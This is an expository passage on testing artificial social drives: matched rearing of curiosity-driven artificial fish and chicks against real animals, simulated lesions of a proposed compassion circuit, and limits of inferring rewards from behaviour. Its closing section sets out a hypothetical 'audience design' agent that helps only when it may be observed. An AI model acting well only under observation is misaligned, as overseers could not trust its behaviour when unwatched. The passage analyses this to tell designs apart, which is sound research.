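Triesch's simulated infant grew up in a much simpler world than any real baby, so any difference in their behavior could come from how they learn or what they experienced. Matched rearing removes most of this uncertainty. Researchers raise animals in a plain, controlled place, raise artificial agents in a virtual copy of it, and give both the same tests. This is the closest existing model of the full test, because the agents start untrained and researchers compare them with animals as they develop. So far, researchers have used fish and chicks, and agents driven mainly by curiosity.

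Justin Wood's laboratory at Indiana University, which has done most of this work, calls the virtual copies digital twins. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) uses a similar term, "embodied digital twin", for a simulation that researchers build from an animal's recorded behaviour and brain activity. Such a simulation matches the recordings because researchers fitted it to them. Wood's agents never receive the animals' data, so it is more informative when they match the animals.

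### Curiosity as the only motive

The laboratory began with artificial agents alone. In *Development of collective behavior in newborn artificial agents*, Lee, Wood and Wood (2021) put ten bird-shaped agents in a bare white room. Each agent saw through a camera on its head and predicted what it would see next. Its reward was the error in that prediction, minus a small penalty for moving. For example, if the agent predicted only a distance, and a companion it predicted to be 3 metres away was 5 metres away, the reward before the penalty would be (5 − 3)² = 4. A wall exactly where the agent predicted would give 0. The other agents are the least predictable things in the room, so an agent rewarded for prediction error learns to keep them in view.

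After a million steps, Lee and colleagues stopped the learning and measured how far each agent stayed from its nearest neighbour. On their scale, 1 means the agents are scattered at random and 0 means they are all in one spot. The group scored 0.22. In a fenced field with grass and trees, agents that had grown up together scored 0.40, while agents that had grown up alone scored 1.19. Agents with a tenth of the usual curiosity reward did not group at all.

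### Artificial fish and real fish

In *Parallel development of social behavior in biological and artificial fish*, McGraw, Lee and Wood (2024) added the comparison with animals. Their animal data came from Hinz and de Polavieja, who had followed zebrafish from 6 to 24 days after fertilisation. McGraw and colleagues raised 20 artificial fish in a virtual tank for two million steps. They saved the fish's networks at 20 evenly spaced points, treated each point as one day of age, and repeated the experiment with four kinds of curiosity reward.

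Hinz and de Polavieja had found that a simple rule describes how zebrafish turn. For part of the time, a fish turns towards a companion picked at random, and otherwise it turns either way with equal probability. If there are N₁ fish on one side and N₂ on the other, the probability of turning to the first side is

P = p × N₁/(N₁ + N₂) + (1 − p) × ½

where p is the share of time the fish spends responding to others. In the real fish, p rose from 0.01 at 6 days to 0.47 at 24 days, and was 0.54 in adults. With two companions on the left and one on the right, a fish with p = 0.01 goes left 50 per cent of the time, and an adult 59 per cent. The artificial fish also became more sociable as they trained. With all four kinds of curiosity, p ended at least as high as in adult zebrafish.

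The rising curve is weak evidence by itself, because any agent that starts by moving at random and ends up sociable will produce one, and because McGraw and colleagues chose which training step counted as which day. The pattern of turns is stronger evidence. According to the rule, an adult with three companions on one side should turn to the empty side 23 per cent of the time, and an adult with two on one side and one on the other should turn towards the single fish 41 per cent of the time. For other values of p, the two percentages change together along a straight line. The artificial fish's turns were close to that line, although nobody had adjusted them to fit it.

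The artificial fish did not match zebrafish in every respect. A zebrafish with companions on only one side is as likely to turn towards one fish as towards three, as the rule predicts, but the artificial fish turned towards three more often. Zebrafish also swim both side by side and in line, while the artificial fish mostly swam in line. McGraw and colleagues suggest that both kinds of fish keep their companions in view, but a zebrafish has an eye on each side of its head and the artificial fish had one camera at the front. If so, a difference in social behaviour came from the body rather than from any drive.

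### Preferring familiar colours

In another experiment, Engeszer, Ryan and Parichy raised young zebrafish for several months with companions of one of two pigment types, then let each fish choose between two shoals. The fish preferred the type they had grown up with, whatever their own colour, and spent about 62 per cent of their time near it.

McGraw and colleagues raised four orange fish in one virtual cup and four blue fish in another, then stopped their learning and gave them the same choice. Most spent almost all their time with the familiar colour. When all eight shared a tank, they separated by colour. The reward function contained nothing about company, colour or groups, yet the fish had learned to gather, to prefer their own group and to segregate.

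*Parallel development of social preferences in fish and machines* (McGraw, Lee and Wood, 2023) describes an earlier version of the experiment and gives results for each artificial fish. The eight spent an average of 85.9 per cent of their time with the familiar colour, but five spent more than 90 per cent and the other three between 55 and 63 per cent, which is nearer the real fish's average. All eight had the same drive and surroundings, and differed only in their random starting weights and in what happened to them in the cup.

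In the 2024 experiment's two controls, simulated fish raised alone showed little or no preference, as did most of those whose curiosity reward was a thousandth of the usual strength. Real fish also need early company. UC San Diego's *Researchers Identify Brain Circuits Tied to the Behavior of Schooling Fish* describes glassfish that grew up outside groups and schooled very poorly.

The fish's taste for the unpredictable leads them to prefer the familiar because their learning stops. While it continues, each fish finds its companions surprising and learns to approach them. Once the researchers freeze the network, the fish keeps approaching whatever it learned to approach, although it no longer gets any reward. McGraw and colleagues expect that a fish that kept learning would continue to look for surprises and would probably not come to prefer its own group.

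They compare the freeze to the short period in which young birds imprint, although the artificial fish had no inborn detector like the one in Byrnes's gosling sketch. At least some social learning continues in living zebrafish. Harvard MCB's *How Experience Shapes the Social Brain* reports that larvae quickly adapt their social preferences to how crowded their recent groups were. An artificial fish with a frozen network cannot do this, so moving both kinds of fish between crowded and sparse tanks would be a harder test of the model.

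Real zebrafish may seek company without relying on curiosity at all. Neuroscience News' *A Brain Network for Social Attraction* describes a specialised pathway, running from the retina deep into the brain, that lets young zebrafish detect and approach their own kind. This seems more like the detectors in Byrnes's circuit than like general curiosity. McGraw and colleagues speculate that evolution did not need special social mechanisms, but they say they have shown only that curiosity is sufficient for this behaviour, not that it is necessary. A dedicated pathway may have evolved anyway, perhaps because it works sooner or more reliably.

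### Chicks imprint more reliably

The artificial chicks fell short on reliability. In *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023) used data from chicks that hatched in darkness and lived alone in a chamber with two screens. For the first week, one screen showed a single object rocking back and forth every six seconds. Researchers then tested whether each chick stayed near the object or near a blank screen. Pak and colleagues raised 312 artificial chicks in a virtual copy of the chamber, using three kinds of curiosity.

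| | Real chicks | Artificial chicks |
|---|---|---|
| Average time near the object (chance is 50%) | 88% | 59% |
| Individuals that imprinted | 100% | 37% |
| Individuals that recognised the object from new angles | 87% | 5% |

Agents with one of the three kinds of curiosity spent an average of 67 per cent of their time near the object, and agents with another averaged exactly 50. Lee and colleagues had got better results in a similar experiment, where agents preferred their own object to every new one, but that object moved around the room at random. The rocking object was much easier to predict, so a curious agent may soon have had little left to learn from it.

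Real chicks do not depend on surprise alone. Freeland, Emmerson and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing preferences for adult versus juvenile features in young animals*, found that newly hatched chicks approach red and large things without any training. In Versace and de Bivort's model, several weak inborn preferences like these combine to guide a newborn animal, and Queen Mary University of London's *Unsupervised strategies for naive animals* suggests testing the model on artificial systems as well as animals. The virtual chamber would suit such a test. If adding a slight attraction to large red objects raised the share of artificial chicks that imprint from 37 per cent to nearly 100, that would be evidence for an innate drive on top of general learning. The laboratory already swaps learning networks into the same artificial chick in *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation*,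 and a researcher could swap reward functions the same way.

Pak and colleagues judged their agents against a "noise band", the range within one standard deviation of the living chicks' average. The chicks averaged 88 per cent with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points, so the band runs from about 81 to 95 per cent, and the artificial chicks' 59 per cent is far below it. Even an average inside the band would not show that the agents matched the chicks, because a group split evenly between 100 and 76 per cent would also average 88. Pak and colleagues therefore argue for comparing the spread of outcomes as well. Unlike the living chicks, which turned out much alike, identical artificial chicks developed in many different ways.

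### Giving up and trying again

Curiosity also failed on another behaviour of zebrafish. If researchers hold a larval zebrafish's head still and move the scenery as if the fish were drifting backwards, it swims hard to hold its position. When swimming changes nothing, the fish gives up for a while, then tries again. Keller, Tornell and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Behavior and Whole-Brain Dynamics Emerge in Embodied Zebrafish Agents*, put a jointed artificial fish in the same situation and compared five drives:

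| Drive | What it rewards | Regular switching? |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic Curiosity Module | Results the fish did not predict | No |
| Random Network Distillation | Unfamiliar sights | No |
| Disagreement | Situations where several world models disagree | No |
| γ-progress | Recent improvement in predictions | No |
| 3M-Progress | Changes in the mismatch between an old memory and the present | Yes |

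With the first four drives, the fish tried various strategies and then settled into constant swimming or constant rest. Two of these drives, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module and Random Network Distillation, had been enough to produce shoaling in McGraw's fish. A drive can therefore reproduce one behaviour of a species but not another.

3M-Progress is Keller and colleagues' own design. Their fish first learns how swimming works in ordinary water, and keeps this memory unchanged. In the new situation it builds a second world model, and the mismatch ε measures how far the two disagree. The reward is the distance between ε and its own running average:

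reward = |average ε − ε|

Suppose ε is 0 while the fish rests and 4 while it swims, because swimming in ordinary water would have moved the scenery. If the running average is 1, swimming earns 3 and resting earns 1, so the fish swims. Swimming gradually raises the average. Once the average reaches 3, swimming earns only 1 and resting earns 3, so the fish stops until the average has fallen again. The old memory never changes, so this cycle can continue indefinitely, whereas ordinary curiosity fades as the fish learns.

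Brain recordings provided a second test. In living fish, certain neurons signal that swimming has failed, and support cells called astrocytes add up these signals until they trigger a pause. Using recordings of about 130,000 neurons and 130,000 astrocytes, Keller and colleagues paired each cell with the unit in the artificial network whose activity most resembled its own. The 3M-Progress network accounted for nearly all the activity that one fish's brain could predict in another's, and did better than networks with other drives and controls such as an untrained network.

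This strongly supports the model of this behaviour, but it was not a surprise prediction, because Keller and colleagues designed the drive with the zebrafish's switching in mind and meant its running average to do the job of the astrocytes. They also shaped the simulated fish's early training so that it practised both swimming and resting. They matched the test situation to the real animals' but not the upbringing, and nothing in the experiment was social. An equivalent test of Byrnes's circuit would look for brain cells whose activity follows a companion's apparent pleasure as the program's variable p does.

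### Predictions for changed conditions

A model that reproduces what animals did may still be wrong about what they would do elsewhere. Fujii, Tsutsui and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Data-driven simulator of multi-animal behavior with unknown dynamics*, using a simulator fitted to recorded movements. Its agents learn to copy real paths and to reach a target, such as a female for male flies and newts or the source of an odour for silkmoths. The study does not match the rearing of agents and animals, because the agents do not grow up as the animals did.

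For the check, Fujii and colleagues changed a condition in the model's input and had it predict how the length of the path would change. In a simulated chase, the model predicted longer paths when pursuers switched from individual to shared rewards, but no reliable change when they switched from shared to individual rewards. The original chases showed no reliable difference between the two conditions, so they do not confirm the prediction. Recorded silkmoths travelled further when they could not sense wind or see, which suggests that restoring these senses should shorten their paths, but the model predicted longer ones. Fujii and colleagues describe this as the expected result, but it appears to contradict their recordings.

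Their check is still worth copying. With matched rearing, a researcher could publish a prediction about an untried upbringing, such as a zebrafish group with three orange members and one blue, and then raise real fish that way to test it.

### Why children are harder

*Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* explains why chicks suit this method. They can walk on their first day and live without a caregiver, so researchers can control everything they see and record them around the clock. Raising a human baby this way would be unethical, and the baby would not survive. Existing human data, such as recordings from head-mounted cameras, come from ordinary homes, where many things vary at once. In *Computational origins of shape perception*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025) trained vision networks on video from cameras worn by adults. The networks learned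 to group objects by shape, but the researchers could not tell from the video which experiences were responsible, so they turned to simulated chick chambers.

Childhood is also much longer than the artificial fish's two million steps, which at ten steps a second amount to about 56 hours, less than 1 per cent of a child's waking time in the first two years. And much of what shapes a child's social behaviour comes through language and culture. An agent that cannot understand "give it back, she's crying" would not have the same childhood, even in a virtual nursery with exactly the same furniture as a real one.

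### From shoaling to compassion

The artificial fish shoal like real ones, but this is almost no evidence about compassion, because none of their reward depends on how their companions feel. A curious agent may even find a fish thrashing in pain more rewarding than a calm one, because its movements are harder to predict. In the shock-and-lever experiment, such an agent would have no reason to give up food to stop the shocks, and might prefer them to continue.

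The fish had no drive for favouritism, but came to favour their own colour because they had grown up with it. An agent with Byrnes's circuit might likewise spend most of its time with familiar companions and have few chances to sympathise with anyone else. A researcher could raise such agents in single-colour and mixed groups, then give them the earlier lever test for favouritism.

Rats would be more suitable than fish for a comparison with living animals, because rats free trapped companions they feel friendly towards. Researchers could control which other rats a pup grows up with and raise artificial agents in the same combinations. The match between animals and agents would be looser than with chicks, because a rat pup needs its mother, so the virtual cage would need a mother too.

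## Disabling parts of the circuit

An agent can behave exactly as its designer predicted even if one of its parts contributes nothing. In Yoshida and Man's trials, coupled agents with an untrained self-decoder still kept their partners alive for more than a thousand steps. Someone who watched only the feeding would have wrongly concluded that the decoder helped. A *simulated lesion*, named after the neurological term for an area of damage, tests whether a part contributes by disabling it and measuring what changes. If the concept finder in Byrnes's circuit supplies information about a companion's feelings, an agent without it should stop responding to those feelings but still be able to feed itself.

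Sanyal lesioned the handwritten controller of an agent that carries food along a corridor to a partner. One lesion cut the coupling between the partner's distress and the agent's own regulation. Another left the coupling in place but fed it a false value for the partner's energy. The agent never delivered the food after either lesion, but it still did after a sham lesion that left the coupling intact. The false-value lesion is more informative because the agent still received an extra signal and only the signal's accuracy had changed.

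In Sanyal's one-step task, the coupled controller scores passing the food 0.077 higher than eating it. With the coupling cut, it scores passing 0.400 lower than eating, exactly as a controller that never had the coupling does, because nothing in this controller learns. Removing a part from an agent that learned with it in place will not usually produce the same agent as one that never had the part, so lesions in learning agents need a more careful procedure.

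### The procedure

The experimenter should write down the deficit expected from each lesion before testing, because explanations for chance results are easy to invent afterwards. Testing five lesions against ten abilities gives 50 comparisons, and at the usual 5 per cent threshold two or three of them will look significant by chance.

The next step is to train an agent, copy it, and disable the part in one copy. The copies have the same training history, so chance events during training cannot explain a difference between them. Another copy gets a control lesion in an unrelated part of similar size. For example, if the concept finder has 64 units, the control might disable 64 units that respond to the colour of the floor. When the lesion removes a source of reward, the control should remove about as much non-social reward, such as the reward for warmth, because losing any reward may change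 an agent's behaviour. As in the shock-and-lever experiment, the whole comparison needs repeating over perhaps 20 training runs.

Each copy should be tested on the ability it ought to lose and on abilities it ought to keep. A study of patients with brain damage, *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation*, shows why. It measured how quickly a reward lost its appeal as the effort needed to earn it rose. Rewards for another person lost their appeal about twice as fast for patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes, as for patients with damage elsewhere. The two groups hardly differed when the reward was for themselves, whereas general tiredness would have affected both kinds of reward.

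### What each lesion should do

In the simplified formula for the circuit, reward = k × C × a × f × p, setting any term to zero removes all the social reward. Agents that had lost the social attention reflex (C), arousal (a) or the friend-or-enemy setting (f) would then treat their companions in much the same way, making it hard to distinguish the effects of each part. Holding a signal at a typical value is often more informative, because the signal stops carrying information while the rest of the circuit keeps working.

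Suppose k = C = 1 and a companion is in pain, with p = −0.6. Arousal is 0.8 for a companion who matters and 0.2 for one who doesn't, and f is 0.8 for a friend and −0.8 for an enemy. The agent itself is content, at +0.6. The sight of the companion then brings these rewards:

| Lesion | Friend who matters | Friend who matters little | Enemy who matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.38 | −0.10 | +0.38 |
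| Any one term set to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Arousal held at 0.5 | −0.24 | −0.24 | +0.24 |
| Friend-or-enemy setting held at 0.8 | −0.38 | −0.10 | −0.38 |
| Attention gate removed | +0.38 | +0.10 | −0.38 |

The last row shows the effect of removing the gate that normally shuts out the agent's own bodily feelings while the reflex reads a companion's. Without this gate, the agent mistakes its own mood for its companion's, so a contented agent would enjoy seeing a friend suffer, and an agent in pain would find a happy friend distressing.

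The wider predictions below are inferred from *Neuroscience of human social instincts* and are not Byrnes's own:

| Part disabled from birth | What should be lost | What should survive |
|---|---|---|
| Social attention reflex, removed | Compassion, spite and the wish for approval, all together | Finding food, avoiding injury, recognising individuals |
| Arousal, held constant | Stronger reactions to people who matter; some of the wish for approval, because eye contact no longer has extra force | Compassion for friends and spite towards enemies |
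| Friend-or-enemy setting, held at "friend" | Spite and schadenfreude | Compassion and the wish for approval, now extended to enemies |
| Attention gate, removed | Any match between the companion's feelings and the agent's help | Strong reactions to companions, which now follow the agent's own mood |

A lesion can also add behaviour. If a programmer builds the friend-or-enemy setting as two groups that inhibit each other, as Byrnes suggests, and then disables the "enemy" group, nothing inhibits the "friend" group, and the agent may become friendlier to everyone. The tests should therefore measure gains in behaviour as well as losses.

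### Before learning or after it

Drives shape behaviour partly through what an agent learns, so the timing of a lesion matters. An agent that lacks the social attention reflex from birth never learns to mind a friend's pain, but an adult that loses the reflex has already learned to, and the learned value takes time to fade. At the rate in the earlier toy calculation, a value of −0.24 would shrink to about −0.03 after 20 sightings. A test straight after the lesion might therefore find almost normal helping. The experimenter should repeat the test as the agent goes on learning, and run another copy with learning switched off to measure the effect of the stored value alone.

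Disabling the signal that trains the concept finder should have a different effect. An agent that lacks this signal from birth should never learn to read anyone's feelings, while an adult that loses it should still be able to use what the finder has already learned.

Neurologists reason in the same way about the amygdala, a cluster of cells deep in each side of the brain that is involved in emotion. *The impact of early and late damage to the human amygdala* (Shaw, Lawrence and colleagues, 2004) compared 15 people whose amygdala was damaged from birth or early childhood with 11 people who had a healthy amygdala removed during epilepsy surgery as adults. The early group did worse than every other group at advanced tests of understanding other minds, such as noticing a tactless remark. The late group did as well as the comparison groups. Shaw and colleagues concluded that the amygdala may help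 people develop this skill but not be needed to use it.

Two patients in *Acquired theory of mind impairments in individuals with bilateral amygdala lesions* are evidence against that conclusion. Each had adult-onset damage to both amygdalae, and they scored 5.17 and 1.83 standard deviations below normal at recognising tactless remarks. Epilepsy surgery normally leaves one amygdala in place, which may explain the disagreement.

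### Weakened signals and stuck ones

Removing a part of the circuit shows whether a behaviour depends on it, while weakening the part shows how closely the behaviour tracks its strength. In the shock-and-lever experiment, an agent with the full circuit should give up food worth up to about 0.2 to spare its companion. Halving k should lower that limit to 0.1. But if pulling the lever always means giving up food worth 0.05, the agent will keep pulling it until k falls below a quarter of its normal value, and the experimenter will see no effect until the behaviour suddenly stops. The tests therefore need to vary how much food the agent gives up.

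Prasad (2026), in *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, modelled seven disorders, including anxiety, depression and addiction, by making graded changes to how an agent appraises events, with a single setting for each disorder. Prasad fixed the test for each symptom in advance and did more than a thousand runs, using ten random starting points and four controls. Every symptom grew steadily with its setting, and no control reproduced the effect.

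The depression and addiction settings also produced a *double dissociation*, in which each of two changes affects a different ability and spares the other. This is stronger evidence than a single deficit, which could appear just because one test is harder. The result held in a three-dimensional world with a standard vision network. None of these disorders concerns sympathy, and Prasad designed each setting to imitate its disorder, so the experiment is more useful as a template than as evidence about patients.

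A signal can also get stuck on. If the social attention reflex is stuck on from birth, the concept finder never learns, just as it never learns in an agent that always has company. If the reflex gets stuck on in adulthood, the agent may react to a box as though it had feelings. If agents can be harmed, the lesion most likely to harm them is a displeasure signal that is stuck on.

### The Donkey Kong transistor

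Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested neuroscience methods on a chip that engineers understand completely, the processor of an early Atari games console. They simulated its 3,510 transistors, removed them one at a time, and checked whether the machine could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 each affected only one or two games.

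The transistors that stopped only Donkey Kong when disabled carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, and have no special connection with any game, so calling one a "Donkey Kong transistor" would be misleading.

Helping a companion also takes many operations, so a researcher who tested nothing else might call the social attention reflex the "compassion part", although spite depends on it equally. Jonas and Kording suggest that their lesions would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. This is easier with a simulated agent, where the experimenter can ignore helping and check whether p still follows the companion's actual pleasure.

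Jonas and Kording used lesions to discover what unknown parts did. Someone testing Byrnes's circuit has a much easier task, because each part already has a stated function and the test is whether that function is right. This advantage doesn't apply inside the world model and the value function, where units acquire their functions during learning and nobody has specified what each one should do.

They also describe a stricter standard, under which scientists understand a region when they can replace it with an artificial component. An experimenter could disable the concept finder and have the simulator supply the companion's true pleasure value instead. If normal helping returns, the finder probably contributed only that value. If it doesn't, the finder had another role, or the rest of the agent had adapted to its errors.

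### Redundancy, compensation and knock-on effects

Two parts are redundant if either can produce the behaviour alone. Suppose an agent has the full circuit and also an innate liking for a companion's contented squeak. It might pull the lever in 70 per cent of tests when intact, 66 per cent without the circuit, 67 per cent without the liking for squeaks, and 5 per cent without both (the figures are invented). Disabling only one of them at a time would suggest that neither matters. Finding redundancy requires disabling parts in pairs, and ten parts make 45 pairs.

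If the agent compensates for a lesion, the ability drops at first and then recovers as the agent learns another way to do the same thing. For example, an agent that has lost its sympathy might start helping again because it learns that its caregiver praises helpers. A copy with its learning switched off should not recover. If praise is the new motive, the recovered agent should help less when nobody is watching.

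A knock-on effect is damage to an ability that the missing part does not directly support. An agent without the social attention reflex may seldom look at its companions, and so learn too little about them to follow their gaze. If the experimenter restores the reflex and gaze following returns only after long practice, the agent had failed to follow gaze because it lacked experience. Something similar may happen in people. *A review of neuroimaging studies of race-related prejudice* describes a patient with early damage to both amygdalae who could not recognise fear in faces. The researchers who studied her later suggested that her underlying problem was a failure to use information from other people's eyes.

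Damage to one brain region does not always disrupt the regions connected to it. *Amygdala lesions do not compromise the cortical network for false-belief reasoning* found that the network people use to work out what others mistakenly believe remained intact after damage to the amygdala, even though the two are closely connected.

Lesions in different places can also cause similar deficits. *Neonatal lesions of orbital frontal areas 11/13 in monkeys alter goal-directed behavior* reports that monkeys with orbital frontal damage from birth had nearly the same pattern of difficulties on three tasks as monkeys with early amygdala damage. The two regions work closely together, and damage to either could disrupt the same pathway.

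### Amygdala damage and psychopathy

Byrnes tentatively places the predictor of one's own arousal in the amygdala and the concept finder in the medial prefrontal or cingulate cortex. If he is right, amygdala damage should make other people seem less important without removing the ability to recognize their pleasure.

One study partly fits. In *Steeper social discounting after human basolateral amygdala damage*, Kalenscher, Lüpken and colleagues (2025) asked five people with damage to one part of the amygdala on both sides of the brain how much money they would share with others, from the person closest to them to a random stranger. The five were less generous than 16 healthy people, and their generosity fell more steeply with social distance. According to Scientific American's *How a Tiny Brain Region Guides Generosity*, one of them was ungenerous even to her closest friend.

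Lower arousal could produce this pattern, depending on how the damage works. Suppose arousal is normally 0.8 for a close friend and 0.3 for a stranger. If damage subtracts 0.25 from both, 69 per cent of the concern for the friend remains but only 17 per cent of the concern for the stranger. If damage halves both, concern falls by the same proportion for each. Byrnes does not say which to expect, so the fit is weak evidence for his circuit.

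In *Empathy motivation is preserved following amygdala damage*, Scheffer, Reber and colleagues (2026) let people choose between sharing the feelings of a child in a photograph and describing the child's appearance. Patients with damage to one amygdala chose to share feelings 43 per cent of the time, patients with damage elsewhere 39 per cent, and healthy people 52 per cent, but the differences were not statistically significant. With about 20 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest effect, and the patients' other amygdala may have compensated. Scheffer and colleagues also mention a woman with damage to both amygdalae who gave her only winter coat to a freezing stranger. They distinguish the ability to empathise from the motivation to do so, and this distinction applies to agents too.

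Psychopathy is a looser comparison because no known lesion defines it. Weak social signals are a closer analogy than missing ones. Low arousal is an old explanation of psychopathy, but the review *Psychopathy and arousal* (1977) found that psychopaths' arousal varied more than other people's and was not simply low. *What can philosophers learn from psychopathy?* cites at least four studies in which psychopaths reported normal concern for others and one in which some reported less, though these self-reports may be unreliable. In the formula, a small value of k, C or a would produce an agent that cares little about anyone, so the agent's resemblance to psychopaths would not show which signal is weak in people.

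## Telling rival specifications apart

The simplified formula for the circuit multiplies its terms, so an agent with k = 1 and arousal of 0.4 gets the same social reward as one with k = 0.5 and arousal of 0.8. Nobody could tell the two apart by watching them. Similarly, simulated agents might match children on every measure in a comparison but have a drive that no child has, and a search by simulated evolution may find several drives that match equally well. To choose between such specifications, researchers need to know which differences show up in behaviour, and in which situations.

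### Working backwards from behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) proposed using it on natural systems as well as machines. According to the review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one of their two motives was to model how humans and animals learn.

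Ng and Russell described all the reward functions that make a given policy optimal. In every situation s, the action the agent takes, π(s), must be worth at least as much as any alternative a, counting future reward:

Q(s, π(s)) ≥ Q(s, a)

If an agent gives up food worth 0.1 to spare its companion a shock, sparing the companion must be worth at least 0.1 to the agent, but it could be worth 0.11 or 50. A reward of zero for everything, including the food, would also fit this choice, because every action would then be equally good.

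Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish harmless ambiguity about rewards from ambiguity that matters. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four situations lead to the same best choices as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 in every possible environment, so they differ only in units. The ambiguity matters when reward functions lead to the same best choices in the environments observed so far but would lead to different ones in a new environment.

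In their example, an agent in a maze always walks to square x and stays there. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps square y is too, but less so. The experimenter can move the walls so that x is 11 steps away and y is only four steps away. If the agent now settles at y, then y is rewarding. With a discount factor of 0.8, y must also be worth at least 0.8⁷ (about 0.21) times as much as x.

Amin and Singh also simulated agents in mazes of 100 squares, where the largest reward was 10. They tried more than a thousand ways of inferring the rewards from a single maze. On average, even the best was wrong by more than 5 on at least one square.

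### Rewards that cancel out

A programmer can add some rewards to an agent without changing its best policy. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed how. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. Each move from s to the next state s′ then earns an extra reward of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is *potential-based shaping*. In a two-state example, the companion is either hurt, with a potential of 0, or well, with a potential of 1, and γ is 0.9.

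| Change in the companion | Extra reward |
|---|---|
| Hurt to well | 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 |
| Stays well | 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1 |
| Well to hurt | 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 |
| Stays hurt | 0 |

This looks like sympathy, since the agent gets a reward when its companion recovers and a penalty when its companion is hurt. But if the companion recovers and stays well, the agent gets 0.9 once and then −0.1 at every later step. After discounting, the later penalties add up to −0.9, so the total is 0, the same as if the companion had stayed hurt, and an agent that plans perfectly would not give up any other reward to help.

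Yoshida and Man's reward for a fall in the partner's drive comes close to this. If they had multiplied the partner's drive after each step by the discount factor γ, that part of the reward would have been pure shaping, and the best policy in a world that never ended would have ignored the partner.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other kind of added reward, apart from a change of scale, will change the best policy in some environment. A suitable experiment could therefore, in principle, detect it.

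### What a second environment reveals

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how much stays hidden when researchers watch an agent in only one environment. Their agent chooses better actions more often but sometimes takes worse ones. For any value function v, however strange, they found a reward function that leads to exactly the observed policy:

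r(s, a) = λ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (average v of the next state)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, and λ measures how random its choices are. With two states and two actions, the reward function consists of four numbers. The policy supplies only two, the probability of one action in each state, so two numbers remain free. Observing the agent for longer does not remove this freedom. The same limit appears in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to much more general worlds.

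Cao and colleagues proved that a second agent with the same reward function can resolve the ambiguity, except for a constant, if it has a different discount factor or lives in a sufficiently different world. In the two-state example, the shaping rewards in the table cancel only at γ = 0.9. For a less patient agent with γ = 0.5, the later penalties add up to just −0.1, so the companion's recovery is worth 0.8 and the agent would give up food worth almost that much to help.

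Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analysed the case where two agents differ only in their discount factors. A programmer can set the discount factor of a simulated agent but not of a child. Patient and impatient children might provide a similar comparison, but only if their drives were otherwise the same, which is doubtful.

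Two worlds can also differ too little to be useful. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) describes an agent rewarded for being in one of two states. In both worlds where researchers observe it, its actions have little or no effect on which state comes next, so a reward function with the opposite sign fits its behaviour almost perfectly. In a third world, where the agent can choose to stay in the rewarded state, the reversed reward function makes it prefer to leave. Likewise, an agent that can only watch its companion suffer gives almost no evidence of whether it is compassionate or spiteful.

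*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) shows that observing one fixed pair of policies may not be enough to recover a player's reward function, or even one that leads to nearly the same responses. Experimenters should therefore vary the behaviour of an agent's companions as well as the room and its contents. For example, a companion that never returns favours could help to separate sympathy from self-interest.

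### What growth curves add

These theorems describe agents that have finished learning. A child or a simulated agent is still learning, and shaping can affect its progress without changing the best policy. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a learner that balances a pole on a cart and gets a penalty only when it crashes. An extra penalty for leaning teaches it much earlier that tipping over is bad. A badly chosen potential can slow learning and waste exploration.

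Suppose that each act of help in the two-state example carries a penalty of 0.1. The shaping rewards cancel, so the best policy is never to help. But a new learner starts by valuing both states at 0, and its first act of help seems to earn 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. It keeps helping until it learns that each step beside a healthy companion brings a reward of −0.1, which takes more than 200 such steps at a learning rate of 0.1. A learner without shaping would also end up unhelpful, but it would help only while exploring.

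However, growth curves cannot separate every pair of designs. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares a learner that gets shaping rewards with one that gets none but starts with higher values for some states. If the second learner's starting values are higher by exactly the potential used to compute the shaping rewards, both learners make the same corrections from the same experience. They also choose each action with the same probability, provided their choices depend only on the differences between values.

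In the example, the second learner starts out expecting a healthy companion to be worth 1, and gradually learns that it is worth nothing. Even a complete record of its development would not show whether it had an innate drive or a mistaken innate expectation. Wiewiora's proof applies to learners that store a separate value for each action in each state. In a neural network, correcting one value also changes others, so the two learners might develop differently.

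### Helping when nobody sees

Sympathy and the wish for approval can produce the same behaviour until the audience changes. Suppose helping lowers an agent's reward by 0.3 and gives its companion 1 unit of relief. An agent with the *sympathy design* gains 0.5 for each unit of relief. An agent with the *audience design* gains 0.5 only if someone sees it help, which happens with probability q. Neither agent can tell in advance whether anyone will see.

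The sympathetic agent gains 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 by helping, whatever q is. The other agent gains 0.5q − 0.3 on average, so it should help only if q is above 0.6. In a nursery where q = 0.8, both always help, so data on their best choices can't distinguish them, however much we collect. At q = 0.2, the sympathetic agent still gains 0.2 by helping, but the other would lose 0.2, so it doesn't help.

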